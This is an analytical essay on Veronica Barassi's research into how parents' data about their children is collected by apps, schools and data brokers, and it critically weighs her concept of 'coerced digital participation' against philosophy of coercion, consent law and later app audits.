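# Veronica Barassi on datafied citizens and coerced digital participation

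## The family research behind the argument

Veronica Barassi, an anthropologist of media at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, argues that parents increasingly have no real choice but to hand over their families' personal data, because the schools, doctors, banks and other services they need now rely on it. Her argument centres on children. Adults start producing data about a child before birth, and Barassi thinks that companies and institutions use such data to draw conclusions about who the child is and how they will behave.

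Barassi did the research while teaching at Goldsmiths, University of London. In a 2018 keynote lecture, she explained that ethnographers in her school of anthropology spend time with people, write down what they see, including their own reactions, and build theory from the notes rather than setting out to test a hypothesis. Her results are therefore mostly descriptions and concepts, with few numbers.

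Datafication is the turning of everyday life into digital data that someone can store, combine and analyse. Barassi's mother kept a handwritten journal of her baby's feeds, naps and nappy changes in a drawer, where nobody outside the family could read it. A parent who types the same entries into an app gives a company data it can merge with other records and sell. Data traces are the records left in digital systems by a person's activities, or by other people's activities concerning that person. A newborn has many data traces, all created by other people. Surveillance capitalism is the scholar Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economy in which firms profit by collecting personal data and predicting behaviour from it. Barassi uses the term a little more broadly, also applying its "logic" to schools and health services that gather data without selling predictions.

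### Fifty parents in two cities

Barassi spent about three years studying families in London and Los Angeles with children aged 0 to 13, for a project called Child | Data | Citizen. The research rests mainly on 50 semi-structured interviews with parents. *The Child as Datafied Citizen* (Barassi, 2018) also reports a year of participant observation, two focus groups and a "digital ethnography" of eight families, whose social media she followed for months. Barassi was raising young daughters at the time, and *Child Data Citizen* (2020), the book that came out of the project, draws on two years of notes about her own family. She also examined social media platforms, baby and pregnancy apps, and home hubs such as smart speakers, along with the privacy policies, business models and patent applications behind them.

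Her descriptions of the project differ in some details. She gives the length of the digital ethnography as nine months in the 2018 chapter and eight in the book. She lists two AI toys in the chapter, four in the keynote, and none in the book, which lists four education platforms. The project seems to have changed as it went along, and these differences don't affect her argument.

The age range comes from an American law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA, requires commercial websites and apps to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. According to staff guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, Congress chose that age because it considered younger children especially vulnerable to marketers and less able to understand online data collection. American services must do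 the same for children abroad, so the age range makes some sense for London too. The FTC's amended COPPA rule still applies to under-13s. It took full effect on 22 April 2026, as the lawyers Dupree and Bates (2026) explain in *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*.

COPPA is an odd law to have picked, though. It covers information that companies collect *from* children. The FTC's staff say it does not apply to information *about* children that companies collect from parents or other adults, which is a large part of what Barassi studied. Pregnancy apps, baby trackers and parents' own searches all fall outside it.

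Long interviews are a good way to learn what parents notice about data collection, what they put up with, what frightens them, and where they quietly cheat. They can't show how common any of this is. The great majority of the 50 parents Barassi interviewed, in two very large cities, did not read terms and conditions, but a national percentage can't be drawn from that sample. She interviewed parents, so the research doesn't show what a ten-year-old makes of the school's app. The project lasted three years, which was too short to follow a baby's data into a job application or a loan decision.

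Barassi's statements on that last point vary. In her 2017 article on pregnancy apps, she wrote that nobody could yet know whether the data would be lost or would end up in a child's later profile. A case study on the British Academy's website, *Critical questions about "dystopian futures" being built into data protection laws*, makes a much stronger claim, listing among the main findings that datafication is already affecting children's right to non-discrimination. (The Academy funded the project from January 2018 to June 2019 with a fellowship of about £91,000.) Interviews with parents can record their fear of discrimination but cannot establish that it is happening.

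Barassi published two articles in the journal *Communication and the Public* in 2016, one of them on activists, digital traces and political profiling. The pregnancy-app study and *Digital citizens?* followed in 2017. *Digital citizens?* describes how activists who tell family stories online also expose their relatives to political profiling. The chapter on the child as datafied citizen appeared in 2018, *Datafied citizens in the age of coerced digital participation* in *Sociological Research Online* in 2019, and the book in December 2020. In the pregnancy-app article, Barassi already describes users' participation as "coerced" and credits the idea to her 2016 work, so she had published it before she held several of the interviews that she later used to illustrate it.

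### How the data gets out

Parents produce some of the data on purpose. Barassi's main evidence for this is the pregnancy-app study, *BabyVeillance?* (2017), which she began at the end of 2015 while waiting for ethical clearance to approach families. She used two app-analytics services to find the ten pregnancy apps with the most reviews from British and American users, though she later described them as the most downloaded. For each app, she looked into who owned it, how the owner advertised it and what its data policy allowed. Over six months she also read 3,570 of the apps' roughly 177,000 user reviews, or about 2%, chosen from those that one of the services listed as most recent or most useful.

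The reviews show both attachment and resentment. When an update to one app wiped its users' records in March 2016, many complained, including a woman furious at losing her "kick count data", the log of her baby's movements. Another user called her app a "best buddy". Anthropologists have long observed that people cling to objects that embody their relationships, and Barassi thinks a kick count is such an object rather than a sign of a silly obsession with numbers. Other reviewers were angry at firms for trying to "monetize their joy". One told fellow users to sign up with a fake email address. A woman who had miscarried months earlier was still receiving growth updates for the baby and, finding no way to stop them, blocked the sender.

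The reviews are vivid, but Barassi acknowledges that they contain almost no information about the people who wrote them. Reviewers may also be unusually pleased or annoyed.

Her reading of the data policies is firmer evidence, at least about what users could learn from them. Many companies reserved the right to pass personal information to "partners" or "contractors" without saying who or how many they were. On BabyCentre's British site, the opt-out link led to a page run by Adobe, where a button stopped the sharing for one browser on one computer, until the user deleted her cookies. Some companies left it to users to check whether the terms had changed. BabyCentre also stated that its services were not meant for children under 13 but that it might collect information about children and babies from their parents, a practice that the gap in COPPA allows. Barassi did not measure what data the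 apps actually sent.

Parents who never install a tracker still leave traces when they look things up online. In *Tech Companies Are Profiling Us From Before Birth*, an extract adapted from the book, Barassi describes finding out on holiday that she was three weeks pregnant and asking Google about hot tubs, cramps and flying. Most of the answers were on BabyCenter, and because she had already studied its data policy, she knew that advertisers could learn of the pregnancy before her mother did. BabyCenter arranges its pages by stage, from trying to conceive up to "big kid", so a parent's choice of page is a fairly good sign of the child's age. At the time of writing, the company named 16 advertising-technology partners, including Google and Amazon. Barassi asks, but does not answer, whether any of these firms follows a child from stage to stage.

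Avoiding this kind of tracking is possible but takes a lot of work. Barassi cites Janet Vertesi, a Princeton sociologist who tried to hide her pregnancy from advertisers in 2014. Vertesi visited BabyCenter through Tor, a browser that hides its users' identities, and concluded that her precautions made her look like a criminal. She is only one person, but she was unusually well-informed, so her difficulty if anything strengthens Barassi's case.

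The remaining data comes from services that families use for other reasons. Mike, a father of two in Los Angeles, described his family's data flows as "massive amounts; unimaginable amounts" and mentioned energy suppliers, schools and doctors. Dan, a London father who used to work in advertising technology, said that every shop and bank now pushed him to download an app or register. Both men were well educated and well paid and had watched the change come gradually, but it shocked Alexandra and Mariana, two mothers on low incomes. Institutions have constraints too. Jay, a grandfather who sat on a school's board of trustees, told Barassi that the budget forced the school to choose software on price and quality rather than on the fairness of the supplier's data policy.

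Barassi's argument depends most on school and medical services, because parents can't change schools or doctors as easily as they can delete a pregnancy app. The interviews are good evidence that these services moved online and that parents felt pressure to use the online versions, but they don't show what a school or surgery then did with the data.

### What the apps send

Barassi relies on technical work by others to trace where data goes after a parent enters it, above all Grundy, Chiu and colleagues (2019), *Data sharing practices of medicines related apps and the mobile ecosystem*, published in the *British Medical Journal*. She reports that 19 of 24 mobile health apps shared user data, and that the companies receiving it shared it in turn with 216 "fourth parties", only three of them in the health sector. Those figures are in the original paper, but they show less than her summary suggests.

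The apps were all for managing, prescribing or looking up medicines. Grundy and colleagues started from 821 Android apps and discarded those with irrelevant names, such as "Pregnancy Calendar". They also deliberately chose apps that were likely to share user data. Each app had to request at least one permission that Google classes as "dangerous", or its developer had to state that it collected or shared user data. Nineteen of the 24 apps is 79%, and Grundy and colleagues warn that nobody knows how this sample compares with health apps in general.

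Barassi writes as if the 216 fourth parties had received users' data, but Grundy and colleagues call this onward sharing hypothetical. They invented four users (a doctor, a pharmacist and two consumers), assigned one to each app, and ran the app 14 times to learn what its normal network traffic looked like. Then they changed a single item, such as the user's location, and ran it again. If the outgoing traffic changed, that item had left the phone. They repeated this for 28 types of data and found that 17 of the 24 apps transmitted something, then added two more from privacy policies to reach 19. They identified the fourth parties separately, by reading the websites and policies of the companies receiving the data and noting whom those companies advertised being able to share it with. From this they drew a map of possible flows, assuming that one person used every app in the sample.

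Even so, there is solid evidence that popular medicines apps routinely sent data to outside companies. They most often shared the device's name and operating system version, and the user's browsing behaviour and email address. A few large firms, including Google's parent Alphabet, were well placed to combine this data.

More recent evidence comes much closer to Barassi's subject. Pybus, Matheson and Lachmansingh (2026), in *Extraction-by-design*, audited 14 of the most downloaded Android baby-tracking apps in Europe and the United Kingdom. Every Android app has a manifest, a file in which the developer declares what data the app may access and which outside companies' software it contains. Pybus and colleagues had two language models read the manifests, checked the models' answers against the files, and compared the results with the privacy labels and policies that parents see. By default,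 ten of the apps had advertising identifiers switched on, which let advertisers recognise the same phone across apps. For eight apps, the privacy label, the policy or both misdescribed the access declared in the manifest. The manifest of What to Expect, which was also in Barassi's sample, contains the labels "miscarriage", "stillbirth" and "child loss".

BabyCentre appears in both studies too. The company promised, in the policy that Barassi read in February 2016, to disclose identifiable information only to contractors and to partners whose offers the user had asked for. BabyCentre now has the same owner as What to Expect, and in the policy that Pybus and colleagues quote, it reserves the right to sell users' health information to advertisers and to share a user's due date. Comparing the policies cannot show whether the company changed its practice or only became more candid about it.

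The audit is also weak evidence against the idea that parents have no choice. Four of the 14 developers left out the identifiers, so a parent who wants a tracker can find a less intrusive one if she can tell which it is. A manifest shows only what an app is built to do. Pybus and colleagues did not record any data leaving a phone, although their abstract states that all 14 apps shared data with third parties.

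Jo, Jameel and colleagues (2026) have begun to take the missing step of recording the traffic for fertility apps, including their pregnancy-tracking features. The news site CyberInsider reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has already run such tests on six period trackers and found very different data practices. Euki keeps health records on the phone and requires no account. Stardust, an astrology-themed tracker, came last because of how much data it shares with other companies.

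## Coerced digital participation and the problem of consent

Parents like Mariana described giving up personal data because the institutions and services they depend on require it. Barassi calls this coerced digital participation. She takes the word "coercion" from Michael Milakovich, who writes on digital government and distinguishes voluntary from coerced participation by citizens. In *Coerced Digital Participation*, a post on the project's website, Barassi explains that she means "forced compliance" with structures, policies and regulations, which need not involve force or violence. This definition is broad enough to include filing a tax return, so calling something coerced in this sense doesn't by itself show that anyone has done wrong.

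The nearest existing idea was digital resignation. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, use the term for giving up data one would rather keep because control seems out of reach. They regard resignation as a rational response to consumer surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage the sense of helplessness behind it. Barassi agrees and saw resignation in most of the families she worked with, but she thinks the concept leaves out coercion. Coercion differs from resignation in the consequences of refusing rather than in how the person feels. A resigned user stops trying to protect her data in order to get a service she wants, whereas a coerced user, on Barassi's account, would be shut out of an important part of social life if she refused.

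In a 2018 post, *No Opting Out?*, Barassi described coercion differently, as a feeling made up of unease, worry and "a perception of inevitability and powerlessness". That is very hard to tell apart from resignation. Her later account is better, because feelings are a poor guide to whether a person could have refused. Ana, a mother in Los Angeles, proudly showed Barassi the app her son's school used for absences, performance and photos. "Of course not," she said when asked if she had read the terms, "and also what choice would I have?" She may have been right, but she liked the app, and Barassi doesn't report that she ever tried to do without it. Louise, a mother in London, had tried to withhold her details by signing up for services with only her initials, until many of them stopped accepting initials and began to require a mobile number that had once been optional.

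More recently, *Data disaffection* (Grover, Widera and Ananny, 2025) traced resignation to a "structural cultivation" of the belief that data accumulation is inevitable. This brings resignation a little closer to Barassi's idea, but it still explains why people stop objecting, whereas Barassi claims that objecting often wouldn't help.

Set out in steps, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Schools, doctors, banks and public authorities increasingly run on personal data.
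2. A family that withholds the data loses the service or pays a serious price for going without.
3. Taking part under that pressure is forced compliance.
4. Consent given under that pressure is not meaningful.
5. Children have even less say, because parents, teachers and doctors agree to the terms for them.

Few people would dispute the first step. The cost of refusing is what decides most cases, and it varies enormously among Barassi's own examples.

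### From the play area to the border

In 2017, after more than an hour in Los Angeles traffic, Barassi took her two hungry daughters to an indoor play area. The employee at the counter asked for the children's names and dates of birth, a home address, a phone number and an email address, "for insurance purposes". The only way to opt out, she said, was not to buy a ticket. Barassi's four-year-old had already taken off her shoes and was waving to her friends, so Barassi handed over the details without reading the terms. Barassi classes this as resignation, which seems right, because leaving would have meant nothing worse than tears and a wasted drive.

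Alexandra's situation was harder. She lived with her husband and two children in a small council flat in south-east London, and sometimes had to wait four or five weeks to see her GP, or family doctor. She could get an appointment sooner by booking online. Her bank was closing branches, so she ended up using its website, though she said she was "resisting it". A month's wait to see a doctor is serious for some illnesses, but Alexandra could still get an appointment without booking online.

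Alexandra had more choice at her children's school. The school was trying to get parents to pay for meals and trips online, but she kept paying every month without the new system. She also found the school's daily emails useful. Both details are in the version of the interview adapted from the book. On the project website, Barassi replaces them with an ellipsis and goes straight from the school to the doctor, which makes it look as if Alexandra had less choice than she did. In both versions, her main complaint was that she didn't know how to use these systems, and she thought she would manage if someone explained them to her. That help would have made her life easier, but it wouldn't have kept any of her data out of the systems.

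Mariana is the strongest case of coerced participation among the families. She was a widow who worked as a cleaner in Los Angeles, and she had managed without email or a smartphone until 2017, when the school of her two youngest children, aged 11 and 13, began to rely on an online platform for homework and messages. She felt she had to learn to use the technology, because if she had stayed offline, she could no longer have followed their schoolwork and the children would have suffered. Barassi doesn't say whether Mariana asked the school for paper copies, which it might have provided.

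Barassi's clearest example of coercion is a hypothetical one, not a case from her fieldwork. She asks readers to imagine someone who refuses to give fingerprints or an iris scan at a border, where refusal can have physical consequences. Almost everyone would call this coercion, but border officers have legal powers that a homework platform lacks. The example therefore does little to show that schools and doctors' surgeries coerce people into giving up data, even though it shows that states can.

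The two better-off fathers, Mike and Dan, faced many of the same demands but minded them less. Dan's old job had put him "ahead of the game". Mike would have preferred privacy but felt he had nothing to hide, whereas Mariana found the data "scary" because she could see how it might harm her family. Barassi infers that inequality shapes how families experience datafication. This is plausible, since filling in the same form can involve much more effort and risk for some people than for others. But she is comparing two fathers with two immigrant mothers, so she can't separate the effect of income from that of migration or schooling.

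### Threats, offers and baselines

A choice can be burdensome without being coerced. Someone who moves to a village without a bus may have to buy a car, but nobody has coerced her into it. Anyone who calls the online booking system coercive needs to explain how it differs.

Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* traces most of the philosophical debate about coercion to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. Nozick defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline for comparison, and Nozick considers two, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. Suppose a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what the owner normally does, but a threat compared with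 what he ought to do. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, so he counts this proposal as a threat.

The online booking at Alexandra's doctor can also be described in both ways. If patients normally wait a month, quicker online booking is an offer. If the health service owes every patient a prompt appointment by whatever route, the surgery is in effect telling her to use the website or wait longer than she should. The interview doesn't establish whether the surgery added a faster route to an already long queue or moved appointments online and so lengthened the queue for everyone else. In the second case, Alexandra would be worse off even by the ordinary baseline.

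Other theories of coercion lead to different conclusions. Alan Wertheimer requires that the proposal be wrongful and that the victim be morally entitled to give in. Nobody would blame Mariana for giving in, but it isn't obvious that a school does wrong by putting homework online. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also allows different baselines depending on what is at issue. Serena Olsaretti's account, which suits Barassi's argument better, holds that a threat coerces when it would leave someone unacceptably worse off, as judged by an objective list of needs. Such a list would presumably include medical care and schooling but not an afternoon at a play area, so her account sorts the cases much as Barassi does.

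It is also hard to identify the coercer. Kiener reports that almost all theorists think people can coerce people but mere circumstances can't. Barassi's definition refers to "structures", and her research shows how hard it can be to name anyone behind them. Jay, the school trustee, said that his school also had little choice because of its budget. David Zimmerman holds that an offer can coerce if the person making it actively keeps the other from something better. A bank that shuts a branch and then promotes its app comes close to that, but a school that buys the software it can afford does not.

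Joel Feinberg drops this condition. In his example, a millionaire offers to pay for a poor woman's child to have life-saving treatment if she will sleep with him. The millionaire didn't cause the illness, but Feinberg counts the offer as coercive because refusing it would have an unacceptable consequence. His account is probably the closest to Barassi's, but it requires a very serious consequence, and the inconvenience of refusing most apps is far less serious than that.

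Her claim about children needs separate treatment, because coercion by threat or pressure requires the coerced person to do something, and a newborn whose mother logs his naps does nothing. It would be more accurate to say that institutions pressure parents and children live with the results. That is a different complaint from coercion, though it may be worse for the children, since they have no choice at all.

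### The worker's bargain

The philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh offers a way to defend much of Barassi's argument without settling what coercion is. In *Surveillance Capitalism* (2021), he compares the users of Google and Facebook with the factory workers described by Karl Marx. Workers need food and housing but can't produce them alone, so they sell their labour to factory owners. Users similarly hand over data to the firms that own the platforms because they need social participation and can't get it alone.

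Venkatesh answers the objection that nobody needs Facebook in the way that people need food by pointing out that isolation damages health, and that people increasingly need a phone or computer to apply for jobs and benefits. His grandmother has never touched a computer and has a good social life, but she built it before these firms existed. What people must do to meet a need can change. Peasants could feed themselves until they lost their land, and a parent could hear about parties by word of mouth until the other parents moved to a Facebook group. Each person who joins a platform makes it harder for everyone else to stay away.

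This supports Barassi's claim about what people lose by refusing, but not her use of the word "coerced". Venkatesh calls the exchange "a voluntary sale". In *Resisting Surveillance Capitalism*, a shorter essay for the magazine *New Socialist*, he adds that users make it "without reasonable alternative choices". The comparison with workers doesn't justify the word either. *Coercive Wage Offers* points out that, on theories that tie coercion to threats, employers don't coerce people by offering them jobs. Venkatesh objects that the firms exploit users, because people can meet a need only by making a deal that benefits the firm and has some disadvantage for them.

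Exploitation seems the better description for pregnancy apps and parents' Facebook groups. A school platform is much closer to an ordinary threat, because the law requires children to receive an education. A parent who keeps a child at home without arranging another education can face penalties, so if the school teaches through a platform, the parent in practice has to accept it. Home education is legal in both England and California, but it was hardly a realistic alternative for a widowed cleaner with four children.

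### What a signature is worth

Barassi doubts that parents' consent is informed, since they can't read everything they agree to, or that it is free, since they couldn't refuse even if they did.

One evening in September 2018, Barassi followed a Facebook link to an article in an Italian magazine and was asked whether she wanted to opt out of personalisation and learn who would receive her data. She said yes and counted 439 privacy policies in the list that appeared. At ten minutes each, they would take about 73 hours to read.

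The ten-minute figure comes from McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, and Barassi misreports that paper's best-known result. She writes that an average American visited 119 websites a year in 2008, that a policy took 8 to 10 minutes to read, and that reading them all would take 201 hours, but 119 policies at that rate would take only 16 to 20 hours. In the original, 119 is the number of different sites that people visited from home in a single month. McDonald and Cranor added visits from work, scaled up to a year, allowed for repeat visits, and arrived at 1,462 sites, or 244 hours at ten minutes each.

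The confusion starts with McDonald and Cranor's own paper. The abstract presents 119 as a lower bound for the year. The conclusion gives the total as 201 hours, but the table of results gives 244. The conclusion also values the lost time at $3,534 a year, which is what their method gives for 244 hours. *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* (Tkacik, 2017), a Carnegie Mellon University article about the work, also uses 244. That is the right figure to quote, although it is a rough estimate because nobody had counted the sites that people visit in a year.

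Shorter policies would help with this problem but not with Mariana's, because she would have needed the homework even if she had understood every word of the platform's terms. Venkatesh makes the same point about stronger consent laws, since people who need a service will click "yes" however clearly a company asks. He thinks a law would have to stop firms from making their services conditional on data.

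European law partly reflects Barassi's view of consent, but it also complicates her argument. According to the preamble of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, consent isn't free if a person can't refuse without suffering for it, and public authorities should generally avoid relying on consent because they have so much more power than the people they deal with. In *No Opting Out?*, Barassi writes that the GDPR requires users to give explicit consent, but this is true only of some uses of their data. Consent is one of six lawful grounds for using personal data under Article 6. The others are a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the organisation or a third party. A state school can usually rely on its public task, and so can a public clinic, together with a separate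 provision for health data.

Under the GDPR, then, consent given under pressure carries little weight, but the remedy is often to process the data on another legal ground. When a school relies on its public task, it doesn't need a mother's consent to process her child's data, so the problem of defective consent doesn't arise. She can object, but the school can overrule her if it has compelling reasons. Barassi's fourth step therefore doesn't apply to much of what schools and clinics do with data, though it still applies when a school sends parents to accept a private company's terms. The rest of her argument doesn't depend on that step, since forced compliance is, if anything, plainer when nobody asks for a signature. The question then is whether the school's task requires that much data, or that particular company.

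American law relies more heavily on parents. The amended COPPA rule still requires parental consent for children under 13 and adds a separate consent for disclosing their information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The rule would cover Mariana's 11-year-old but not her 13-year-old. The FTC considered adding a formal exception for schools but left it out of the amendments. Its older guidance, which lets a school consent on parents' behalf for purely educational uses, remains in place.

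That guidance has limits. According to *the waiver nobody read*, an essay on school technology, Judge Rita Lin found in *Shanahan v. IXL Learning* in November 2024 that neither COPPA nor ordinary agency law makes school districts the agents of parents when they sign contracts with software companies. A school may therefore be able to approve a maths program without binding parents to all of its terms. *Children's Digital Privacy and the Case Against Parental Consent*, published by the *Texas Law Review*, goes further and argues that parental consent no longer protects children adequately online, partly because educational software is becoming a necessity.

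### Saying no to a school

Barassi finished her interviews before the pandemic, and digital platforms have become harder to avoid in schools since then. In *Fit for Purpose?*, a review for the National Education Policy Center in Colorado, Boninger and Nichols (2025) write that these platforms were much less pervasive in American schools as recently as 2019 and now affect nearly every part of teaching. Many districts run everything, including assignments, grades and messages to parents, through a single learning management system, and some make particular products compulsory. Boninger and Nichols add that companies often share the data with others without the knowledge or consent of families or even teachers. Their review argues openly for tighter controls, but its account of how schools use these systems fits what Mariana and Ana described.

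Schools may be unable to leave either. In 2022, Denmark's data protection authority temporarily banned Google from the country's schools after one municipality learned of security concerns about pupils' use of Chromebooks and YouTube. Removing the company permanently proved too difficult, so the authority negotiated changes to the contracts over several years instead. This is the best evidence for Barassi's picture of a structure that nobody quite controls, since even a national regulator, with far more leverage than any parent, found Google too difficult to remove. It also shows that a regulator can change the terms without removing the platform. Sweden adopted policies in 2024 to replace some screen time with books, so dependence on platforms isn't irreversible.

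Amnesty International's *Children's Digital Rights Need More Than a False Promise of Safety* (2026) describes schools and universities that monitor students through safeguarding software, biometric attendance registers and AI analysis of their performance. Amnesty says that children grow used to this surveillance, in most cases without free and informed consent. This is a campaigning organisation's judgement rather than a count of how many families asked to opt out and how their schools responded.

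Barassi met one family who refused. Liz, a mother in south London, kept all photos of her children off social media. When the school asked parents to let the audience take pictures at the school play, she, her husband and a few others were the only ones who wouldn't sign. Other parents objected, but the school had given Liz a form she could decline to sign. Opting out of the system that holds a child's homework is much harder, and a school that let a family opt out would have to find another way to set the work, collect it and report the marks.

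## The child as a datafied citizen

If Liz had signed the form for the school play, other parents would have chosen which pictures of her children to post, what to write under them and who could see them. Barassi thinks data that other people create like this is changing what it means to be a citizen. She calls a person a datafied citizen when others define and judge them as a member of society through data traces, many of which they had no part in making.

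### Who counts as a digital citizen

Scholars were already arguing about the term "digital citizenship" when Barassi took it up, and she reviewed the main accounts in her 2018 keynote. In 2007, the political scientist Karen Mossberger and her colleagues treated digital citizenship as taking part in society through digital technology. Their account makes citizenship a matter of access and skill, and writers on education often treat it as a set of skills that schools can teach. By that standard, Mariana became a digital citizen in 2017, when her children's school pushed her to go online.

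Engin Isin and Evelyn Ruppert argued in 2015 that this leaves too much out. They start from the philosophical idea of a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, such as making a promise. On their account, people become digital citizens by claiming rights online. Amanda Third and Philippa Collin applied a similar idea to children in 2016. Children are not full citizens, but they can challenge the adult world in public. Third and Collin think this ambiguous position makes children's online acts more creative and radical than those of adults.

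Arne Hintz, Lina Dencik and Karin Wahl-Jorgensen shifted the focus from what citizens do to the conditions they live under. They wrote that states and companies watch so much of life that "everything we do leaves data traces". Their later book, *Digital Citizenship in a Datafied Society* (2019), describes citizens as "monitored, categorized, sorted and profiled". *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society* (Hintz, Dencik and colleagues, 2023) adds that citizens have few ways to understand the systems that do this or intervene in their introduction.

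A nine-month-old baby does nothing online, so she is not a digital citizen on any of the first three accounts. Even the fourth account refers to what "we do". Barassi adds the traces that other people leave, and asks what happens when data traces "speak for" and "about us". Taken literally, these phrases mean that a headteacher, an employer or an insurer draws conclusions about someone from records without hearing from that person.

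Barassi had found an early example among the political activists she studied between 2007 and 2013. Paul, a British trade unionist, posted a photo on Facebook of his toddler son sitting on the floor with another boy, with the caption "discussing the details of their vanguard party". She saw that this was a joke, but it also attached a political identity to a child who had no political views.

Paul's post also shows a weakness in Barassi's definition of a datafied citizen. In the 2018 chapter, Barassi writes that children are datafied citizens because they are "coerced into digitally participating to society". But nobody pressed Paul to post the photo. The concept works better without coercion, since other people can describe and judge a child whether or not anyone forced the parents to share information.

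### Why children come first

Debates about citizenship have usually left children out, treating them as "not-yet citizens" or future ones. Barassi thinks children are the key to the relationship between data and citizenship, because adults have left at least some of their data traces themselves, while newborns have left none of theirs.

Children are also easy to judge by their families. Barassi cites the data-justice scholar Linnet Taylor, who argues that data technologies often sort people by group, such as ethnicity or class, rather than by anything they have done. Schools and officials judged children this way long before computers, but Barassi worries that the classification might now follow a child through life.

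In the abstract of her 2019 article, Barassi claims that today's children are the first generation "datafied from before they are born". The claim is sound if it refers to data that someone can easily combine. Earlier generations also had antenatal notes, school reports and medical files, but these were on paper in separate cabinets, and an employer would have had great trouble putting them together.

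### From consumer to citizen

Data brokers are companies that gather information about people from other sources and sell it. In 2014, the FTC published a report on them, which Barassi quotes at length. The brokers' sources included bankruptcy records, voter registrations, purchases, web browsing and warranty cards, and most of the people concerned didn't know their information was being collected. The FTC worried about what buyers might infer from it. A motorcycle dealer could send coupons to people on a list of "Biker Enthusiasts", while an insurer might infer from the same list that they take risks. A "Diabetes Interest" list could similarly lead to discounts on sugar-free food or to a higher-risk rating.

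The FTC called all these people "consumers". Barassi objects that when a company has data on someone's voter registration, religion and ethnicity, that person is no longer just a consumer, and citizens' rights are at stake.

One explanation for the word "consumer" is that the FTC is a consumer-protection agency. Whether an organisation treats people as consumers or citizens depends on the decision it makes with their data, not on the type of data. A shop that uses the voter roll to post catalogues is still treating people as customers, while a police force that buys shopping records is not treating them as customers. Barassi's 2019 abstract has a better version of the argument, in which a system joining private and public bodies profiles people "simultaneously as consumer and citizen subjects". In this version, the harm comes from data crossing between private and public bodies.

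Most items on the FTC's list, such as voter registration and bankruptcies, describe parents rather than young children. In her 2019 TEDx talk, *What tech companies know about your kids*, Barassi cites Fordham University researchers who found education data brokers profiling children as young as two by ethnicity, religion, affluence and social awkwardness. Buyers of the profiles included student-loan and credit-card companies. When the researchers asked one broker for a list of girls aged 14 and 15 who were interested in family planning services, it agreed to provide one.

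American regulation of data brokers has changed unevenly since 2014. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 already restricted reports used for decisions about credit, insurance and jobs, but it didn't cover most marketing lists. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed bringing more brokers under that law in December 2024 and withdrew the proposal the following May. Congress passed a narrow law in 2024 that bars brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. California has gone furthest with its Delete Act, which lets residents use one state website to tell every registered broker to delete their data. Brokers had to start processing those requests in August 2026. The act exempts information from public records, which can include voter registration, so some of the data Barassi considers most civic is also the hardest to remove.

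Britain and the European Union have no separate law for data brokers. The GDPR and its British version apply to brokers as they do to other companies, and generally require a firm that obtains people's data indirectly to tell them it has done so.

### Pia's baby log

Barassi's other main claim about these profiles is that they are often wrong. Pia and her partner, who lived in a middle-class part of Los Angeles, used baby apps to share information about their nine-month-old's feeds and sleep. This seemed a good idea at first, but Pia told Barassi that the apps became "too much work" and that the data they entered was messy and inaccurate. A missing entry could mean that the baby skipped a feed, or that her mothers were too tired to record it.

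Other parents deliberately entered false details to protect their privacy. Barassi also asked parents to imagine what stories someone could tell about their children from the family's data. The same child's data could support contradictory stories about health, class, gender or politics. She therefore rejects the idea that surveillance neatly turns a child into numbers.

The interviews establish that the underlying records were unreliable, but not what companies inferred from them, because Barassi didn't see any company's profile of Pia's baby. Unreliable records can still support a crude conclusion. An advertiser who wants to know whether a household has a baby needs only to learn that someone there uses a baby app. The feeds missing from Pia's log don't affect that inference, but they would matter a great deal if someone used the log to judge the baby's health or her mothers' competence.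 In the keynote, Barassi asked what kind of knowledge anyone could produce from such inaccurate traces and answered that "so far we don't know". In her later TEDx talk, she said that technologies for profiling humans "are never really going to be accurate", which is a much stronger claim than her evidence supports.

Still, possible errors in a profile raise a problem that protecting privacy alone doesn't solve. A company that knew too much about Pia's baby could collect less data, but an inaccurate profile could become more accurate if Pia logged every feed, which would further reduce the family's privacy. Barassi therefore asks for fair representation, transparency and accuracy as well as privacy. A family would need to be able to see and challenge what a profile contains. Deletion is only a partial answer because, as the European Commission explains in a passage she quotes, an organisation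 can keep data that it needs for a contract or a legal obligation, even under the "right to be forgotten".

### The rights at stake

According to the British Academy's case study of the project, Barassi found that datafication affects children's rights to privacy, non-discrimination and moral autonomy. On the project website, she also includes self-definition among these rights.

The privacy argument is the most straightforward. The app studies give good reason to think that companies hold intimate facts about a child's body and home that the child never chose to reveal. The discrimination argument also requires that someone use the data to treat the child worse. If a lender or college judges an applicant by the neighbourhood or income of the family she grew up in, the profile passes the parents' disadvantage on to her. Barassi thinks this would reproduce inequality and stall social mobility.

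Barassi uses "moral autonomy" roughly as the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum does, to mean the freedom to form and revise one's own values. Teenagers need room to say foolish things and change their minds. In the TEDx talk, Barassi says there is "certainly no database" of the stupid things she did and thought as a teenager, and she fears that there may be one for her daughters. Such a database might limit their moral autonomy even if nobody consults it, because a girl who expects an employer to read her posts in ten years may keep quiet.

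Self-definition concerns who gets to describe a person in public. In a 2016 post for the London School of Economics, Barassi argued that people build themselves as citizens partly by controlling their own data and using it to identify with particular moral choices. Paul has already started doing this for his son.

Families have always described their children from birth, and many children later revise that description. Marta, whom Barassi met in Milan, was a trade unionist's daughter who credited her family with her sense of politics but preferred anarchist and grassroots movements to her father's unions. Old Facebook posts would threaten her freedom to differ from her family only if other people kept using them to decide who she was after she had changed her mind.

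### Home life data and the Children's Code

Barassi also tried to change the law. *Home Life Data and Children's Privacy* (Barassi, 2018) describes a report she sent on 18 September 2018 to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, which was gathering evidence for a new code on children's privacy. The head of the campaign group Privacy International co-signed the report.

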